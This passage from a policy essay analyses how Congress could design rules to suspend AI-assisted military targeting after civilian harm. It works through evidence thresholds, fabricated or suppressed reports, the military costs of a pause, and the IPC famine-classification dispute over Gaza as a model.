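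Several senators introduced their own bills. Kirsten Gillibrand's would require senior officials to approve "high-consequence" uses of AI, such as lethal targeting, and to notify Congress, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. Just Security finds that none of the Senate bills provides for a post-strike review or any other response after AI has contributed to civilian harm. Hudson similarly objects that the House bill would not pause a system after a disaster or guarantee a public explanation.

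The proposed repository might not have an entry for the Minab strike, because the software's age warnings were correct and an official could reasonably conclude that no system had failed. Requiring an entry whenever an AI-assisted strike harms civilians would prevent that omission.

The administration has been loosening its restraints on military AI. In January, Liang reports, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. In June President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive that the House wants to extend. In October the Center for American Progress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026), was still urging Congress to put safeguards in the bill, which had not become law by early December.

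### How much evidence should a pause require?

A stop rule can go wrong by pausing a system after a strike that harmed no civilians, or by failing to pause it after one that did. The right threshold depends on how bad each mistake is relative to the other. The numbers in the following example are illustrative.

Suppose a wrongful pause costs 1 and a missed one costs 4. If the probability that the strike harmed civilians is *p*, pausing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × 1, and carrying on has an expected cost of *p* × 4. The two are equal when

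*p* = 1 / (1 + 4) = 20 per cent

so the system should pause whenever the probability is higher than that. The US military's "more likely than not" standard amounts to a threshold of 50 per cent. As a rule for pausing, it would make sense only if the two mistakes were equally bad. A general who thinks a wrongful pause is four times worse than a missed one should want 80 per cent.

Now suppose that 100 of 1,000 strikes harm civilians. Reports of harm follow 60 of those 100 strikes, and also 45 of the 900 harmless ones (5 per cent), because witnesses make mistakes and sometimes lie. That makes 105 reports, of which 60 are true:

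60 / (60 + 45) ≈ 57 per cent

A single report therefore justifies a pause under either threshold.

If one side starts to fabricate reports, false reports may follow 20 per cent of harmless strikes instead of 5 per cent. There would then be 180 false reports and 60 true ones, so the probability that a given report is true would be only 25 per cent. That still meets the 20 per cent threshold, but a rule that required harm to be "more likely than not" would never act on one report alone.

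During a blackout, the lack of a report is very weak evidence that a strike was harmless. Suppose 100 of 1,000 strikes harm civilians, and cut phone lines reduce the share of harmful strikes that anyone reports from 60 to 20 per cent. Then 80 harmful strikes go unreported, along with 855 harmless ones. The probability that an unreported strike harmed civilians is 80 / 935, or about 9 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for all strikes. With the phones working, it would be about 4 per cent.

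The table shows how much these conditions reduce the value of a rule that pauses the system after one report. Over 1,000 strikes, each wrongful pause adds 1 penalty point and each missed pause adds 4. With no rule, the 100 missed pauses would total 400 points.

| Conditions | Harmful strikes reported | Harmless strikes reported | Probability of harm after one report | Cost at a 20% threshold | Cost at "more likely than not" |
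|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 60% | 5% | 57% | 205 | 205 |
| Fabrication | 60% | 20% | 25% | 340 | 400 |
| Blackout | 20% | 5% | 31% | 365 | 400 |
| Both | 20% | 20% | 10% | 400 | 400 |

With fabrication or a blackout alone, the stricter threshold is no better than having no rule, but the lower one keeps some of its value. When both occur, reports are as common after harmless strikes as after harmful ones, so they carry no information and neither threshold protects anyone.

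A report is useful only if it can raise the probability of harm to the threshold. Before any report, the odds of harm are 1 to 9. A 20 per cent threshold corresponds to odds of 1 to 4, so harmful strikes must be at least 9/4, or 2.25, times as likely as harmless ones to produce a report. For a threshold of "more likely than not", they must be more than nine times as likely, and few war zones would offer evidence that good.

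The starting rate of harmful strikes matters just as much, and the attacker may have the wrong one. In the war against Islamic State, the official rate was one harmful strike in 157, while the ground survey near Mosul found about one in five. With the same quality of reporting, one report implies a probability of civilian harm of about 7 per cent at the official rate and 75 per cent at the surveyed rate. An officer who trusted the official rate would, in good faith, dismiss a report that should have stopped the system.

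### When two reports are really one

A second report can settle the matter, provided its author learned of the strike separately. If two independent sources each report 60 per cent of harmful strikes and 5 per cent of harmless ones, both will report about 36 of the 100 harmful strikes but only about two of the 900 harmless ones:

(100 × 0.6²) / (100 × 0.6² + 900 × 0.05²) ≈ 94 per cent

If the second source simply copies the first, the probability stays at 57 per cent.

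Most real cases are somewhere in between. Suppose the second outlet copies the first half the time and otherwise sends its own reporter. Two reports then imply a probability of about 67 per cent, much closer to the figure for one report than to the figure for two independent ones. A program that treated them as independent would put the probability far too high.

Whether reports are independent matters more when some are fabricated. If 20 per cent of harmless strikes produce reports of civilian harm, two independent reports imply a 50 per cent chance that the harm occurred, while two from the same press office still imply 25 per cent. A stop rule should therefore count the people who saw the strike or its aftermath, not the outlets that quote them. Even separate witnesses are not fully independent if they all fear the same armed group or relied on the same hospital list.

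### A limit on recorded deaths

Congress could instead suspend a system once recorded civilian deaths reached a set limit. This would be simpler to apply than judging each strike, but missing and late records would delay the suspension, as they delayed Arkin's adaptor. Even if no records were late, the system would keep running until actual deaths reached the limit divided by the share of deaths recorded.

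If the limit is 50 recorded deaths, the rule would suspend AI targeting after about 85 actual deaths in a connected town where 59 per cent of deaths are recorded. In a besieged town where only 8 per cent are recorded, it would do so after more than 600. The rule would give the least protection to civilians in the besieged town, who may well be in the most danger.

The designers could lower the limit to allow for missing records. At a reporting rate of 8 per cent, a limit of 4 recorded deaths corresponds to 50 actual deaths. But if the true rate were 59 per cent, the system would stop after about 7 actual deaths. The designers therefore need a rough estimate of the reporting rate before the war, when nobody can measure it.

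### Reasons to hide harm and to invent it

A stop rule would change reporting rates, which the examples so far treat as fixed. The attacking side would lose its targeting system whenever evidence of grave harm emerged, which would give it a new reason to suppress such evidence and its enemy a new reason to supply it.

In *Strategic Reporting*, Gibilisco and Steinberg (2023) use game theory to study the first of these incentives. In their model, a government knows whether its forces have used violence that its supporters would find illegitimate, such as killing civilians, and chooses whether to admit it. A watchdog group then decides how hard to investigate, and more effort makes it more likely to find proof. Supporters turn against the government for the harm, and more strongly if the government tried to hide it.

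In the simplest version of the model, the government tells the truth only if

chance of exposure × cost of being caught ≥ cost of admitting the harm

The penalty for a discovered cover-up has to be at least twice the penalty for admitting the harm if half of all cover-ups are discovered, and ten times that penalty if only a tenth are.

A stop rule adds a suspension to the penalties for admitting harm, so it will encourage cover-ups unless the penalties for hiding harm also increase. Congress could make the suspension longer for harm the military hid. Suppose a self-reported incident leads to a three-day pause. Ignoring other penalties, an exposed cover-up should lead to a pause of at least six days if half of cover-ups are exposed, and at least thirty if a tenth are, so that hiding harm doesn't shorten the expected pause.

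The model also casts doubt on whether official and independent sources can fill each other's gaps. Where investigation is expensive or dangerous, watchdogs find less, and a government that expects to hide harm undetected also admits less. During India's war with the Naxalites, a Maoist insurgency, a 2005 law in the state of Chhattisgarh threatened people with six years in prison for contacting suspected rebels, which made independent investigation far riskier. A stop rule that required both an official and an independent source would fail in such places.

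Governments may be especially resistant to partial reforms. Gibilisco and Steinberg find that a government can be worst off when investigating is only moderately easy, because watchdogs then expose some of its cover-ups but it still has too little incentive to be honest. It would do better with watchdogs so weak that they find little, or so strong that supporters believe its denials.

The model does not cover invented harm. It assumes that watchdogs publish only what they can prove, because a fabrication would ruin their reputation and funding. That is reasonable for an established investigative group, but not for a warring government's press office. Ordinary people may also have political reasons to misreport deaths. *Survey Estimates of Wartime Mortality* (King and Mukaigawara, 2025) raises this problem about surveys in conflict zones.

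An armed group can already gain sympathy from a false report. Under a stop rule, it could also gain several days of fewer air strikes, so the share of reports that are false might well rise from 5 to 20 per cent, as in the fabrication example. Reviewers could make lying harder by requiring details they can check, such as names with ID numbers, coordinates that match a strike in the military's log, and images taken before and after.

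Such checks would not help against a group that sought a pause through real deaths by placing its fighters among families and waiting for a strike. Letting reviewers quickly lift a suspension once they had found no fault in the targeting would reduce the incentive to do this, but not remove it.

### What a pause would cost the military

David Deptula, a retired general who led US air operations early in the war in Afghanistan, has seen restrictions prevent strikes. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* reports that at first the four-star general in charge had to approve every bomb dropped there. Deptula says the United States missed a chance to kill Mullah Omar, the Taliban leader, because of this requirement, and asks, "How many people died because we didn't take them out that night?" He also says that in 2015 some targets in Syria took more than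 45 days to approve because the rules required certainty that no civilian would be harmed.

These examples concern approval before a strike rather than a pause after harm, but the concern applies to both. Deptula expects a war with China to involve thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day. An automatic pause in the first week could leave the defenders of Taiwan without their fastest targeting tool while an invasion fleet was at sea. The enemy would also know from the public reports roughly when the pause had begun.

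However, aircraft could still carry out strikes while the software was suspended. According to Just Security, the 1,000 targets of the first day in Iran were ten times as many as staff could process before Maven. By those figures, a force without the software could process about 100 targets a day. The drop would be serious in a war over Taiwan, but in a campaign against fixed targets it would mostly delay some attacks.

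Targeting by hand would not correct an outdated entry like the one for the Minab school, so the suspension would have to cover the suspect data as well as the software.

Frequent pauses are a more serious problem. In a campaign of 13,500 strikes over 38 days, the rates in the earlier example would produce about 1,400 reports of civilian harm, or 37 a day. If any single report could trigger a pause, the system would stop on the first day and probably never restart. The rule therefore needs Hudson's condition that the harm be "grave".

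But rare events are harder to identify correctly. Suppose one strike in 500 causes grave harm, or 27 in the campaign, and reports of such harm follow 90 per cent of those strikes and 0.5 per cent of the others. There would be about 24 true reports and 67 false ones. After a single report, the probability of grave harm would be about 26 per cent, which is above the 20 per cent threshold, yet nearly three-quarters of the pauses would be wrongful. If the rule required two independent reports of this quality, it would trigger about 22 pauses, probably none of them wrongful, but it would miss five of the 27 strikes and have to wait for the second report.

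The military can also object that a pause prevents future deaths only if the same fault would recur. For example, a family may have moved into the target building an hour before the strike, and no change to the software would have helped. If three in ten harmful strikes come from a recurring fault, a report that implies a 57 per cent chance of harm implies only a 17 per cent chance of such a fault, which is below the threshold.

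#### A lower threshold for review

One reply to these objections is to separate the review from the suspension. A review costs less than a wrongful pause, so it needs less evidence. If it costs a quarter as much, and would lead to a pause whenever one was needed, the threshold falls to

0.25 / (0.25 + 4) ≈ 6 per cent

In the earlier example, a strike with no report of civilian harm had about a 4 per cent chance of having harmed civilians when the phones were working, and about a 9 per cent chance during a blackout. Reviewers could therefore leave such strikes alone when the phones were working, but would have to check them during a blackout. This would stop an army from escaping scrutiny by cutting the phone lines. Suspension would still require a probability of at least 20 per cent, and Congress could set a higher threshold for a long suspension.

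Reviewing every unreported strike during a blackout might require more analysts than the military has. Analysts could instead check a random sample and review more strikes if they found problems.

Congress could also exempt strikes made in self-defence or against moving targets, where delay is most harmful, and limit the rule to strikes that rely on the suspect data or software. Keeping the first suspension short would reduce the harm if it proved mistaken, which would justify acting on weaker evidence. But if the suspension expired automatically, the military could wait it out without finding the fault, so the restart should depend on the reviewers' findings.

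Waiting sometimes does little harm, even in combat. Houston Cantwell, another retired general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine about escorting an Army convoy through an Afghan town in 2010. Fighters attacked the convoy from four directions. Cantwell and another pilot could lawfully have bombed the buildings but held back, because civilians were probably nearby and the fire was doing little damage. A gunship arrived 15 minutes later and destroyed the firing positions. The decision might have been very different if vehicles had been exploding, which is a good reason to exempt self-defence from the rule.

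Officers disagree about outside rules. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*, Shanahan, who served for 36 years, says he understands the instinct to say "leave us alone" but also sees a need for legislation. In the same article, Scharre prefers a general framework that leaves the Pentagon free to adapt to new technology. Congress could address both points by requiring the Pentagon to have a stop rule and publish its thresholds, without setting those thresholds in law.

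### Gaza's famine threshold

Aid agencies already apply a numerical threshold in wars, in the definition of famine. The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a system run by UN agencies, charities and other partners, sorts hunger into five phases, of which famine is the worst. An area is in famine when it meets three criteria:

- At least 20 per cent of households face an extreme lack of food.
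- At least 30 per cent of young children are acutely malnourished by weight and height. If only arm measurements are available, analysts can use a threshold of 15 per cent, together with other evidence that conditions are rapidly getting worse.
- At least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation, or from malnutrition combined with disease. For children under five, the threshold is four in 10,000.

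In wartime, analysts can rarely measure all three famine criteria, so the IPC grades the evidence. It classifies a famine as having "solid evidence" when the evidence is clear for all three, and "reasonable evidence" when it is clear for two and analysts infer the third from everything else they know. The Famine Review Committee, a panel of independent experts, checks the finding before the IPC publishes it.

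On 22 August 2025 the IPC announced that Gaza Governorate, which includes Gaza City, was in famine, with reasonable evidence. The evidence on food was clear, and about 16 per cent of children were malnourished according to arm measurements. An IPC committee inferred the death rate because Gaza's system for recording deaths outside hospitals had largely broken down.

Israel rejected the finding, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu called it a lie. Israeli officials said the IPC had halved the malnutrition threshold for Gaza, ignored the criterion for deaths, relied on data from Hamas and left out much of the aid that was arriving. They also said a fuller set of July measurements showed malnutrition below 15 per cent.

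The charge that the IPC halved the threshold is wrong, because its rules already included the arm measurement and analysts had used it in other countries. Still, 15 per cent by arm may not represent the same severity as 30 per cent by weight and height, since the two methods identify partly different children. The disputed July result of 16 per cent was also so close to the threshold of 15 that a somewhat different choice of clinics could have put it below, even if the children were just as hungry.

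The objection about deaths is stronger. In an area of 500,000 people, the threshold means 100 deaths a day, yet Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded fewer than 300 deaths from malnutrition in the whole war. However, the criterion also covers deaths from disease in malnourished people, which that figure mostly leaves out, and low numbers from a broken recording system are weak evidence of few deaths. The committee reasonably inferred that the threshold had been met but did not measure it, as the IPC's grade makes clear.

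The committee had not approved every warning. In March 2024 it had judged famine in northern Gaza to be imminent. More food then reached the north, and in June the committee found that the available evidence did not show famine was occurring. It also declined to endorse a separate analysis by FEWS NET, a US-funded warning network, that famine had probably begun. The March forecast may have helped bring in the food that kept it from coming true, though critics could treat it as a false alarm. In December 2025, two months into the ceasefire, the IPC found that no part of Gaza was still in famine.

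A stop rule could use similar grades, with a short suspension for reasonable evidence and a longer one for solid evidence. It could also borrow the independent committee, whose members should have no part in the war or in selling the software. Israel controlled access to Gaza, so it could have allowed better measurements. If the side that restricts access also gets the benefit of the doubt, it gains by keeping investigators out. A stop rule should therefore accept the lower grade of evidence where a military blocks an inquiry.

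The famine finding obliged no one to act, and the war continued for another seven weeks. Israel still strongly disputed a difference of one percentage point. A government that would lose its targeting system on the day of a finding would have a stronger reason to contest the evidence, so before a war begins, Congress would have to set the criteria and decide who applies them.
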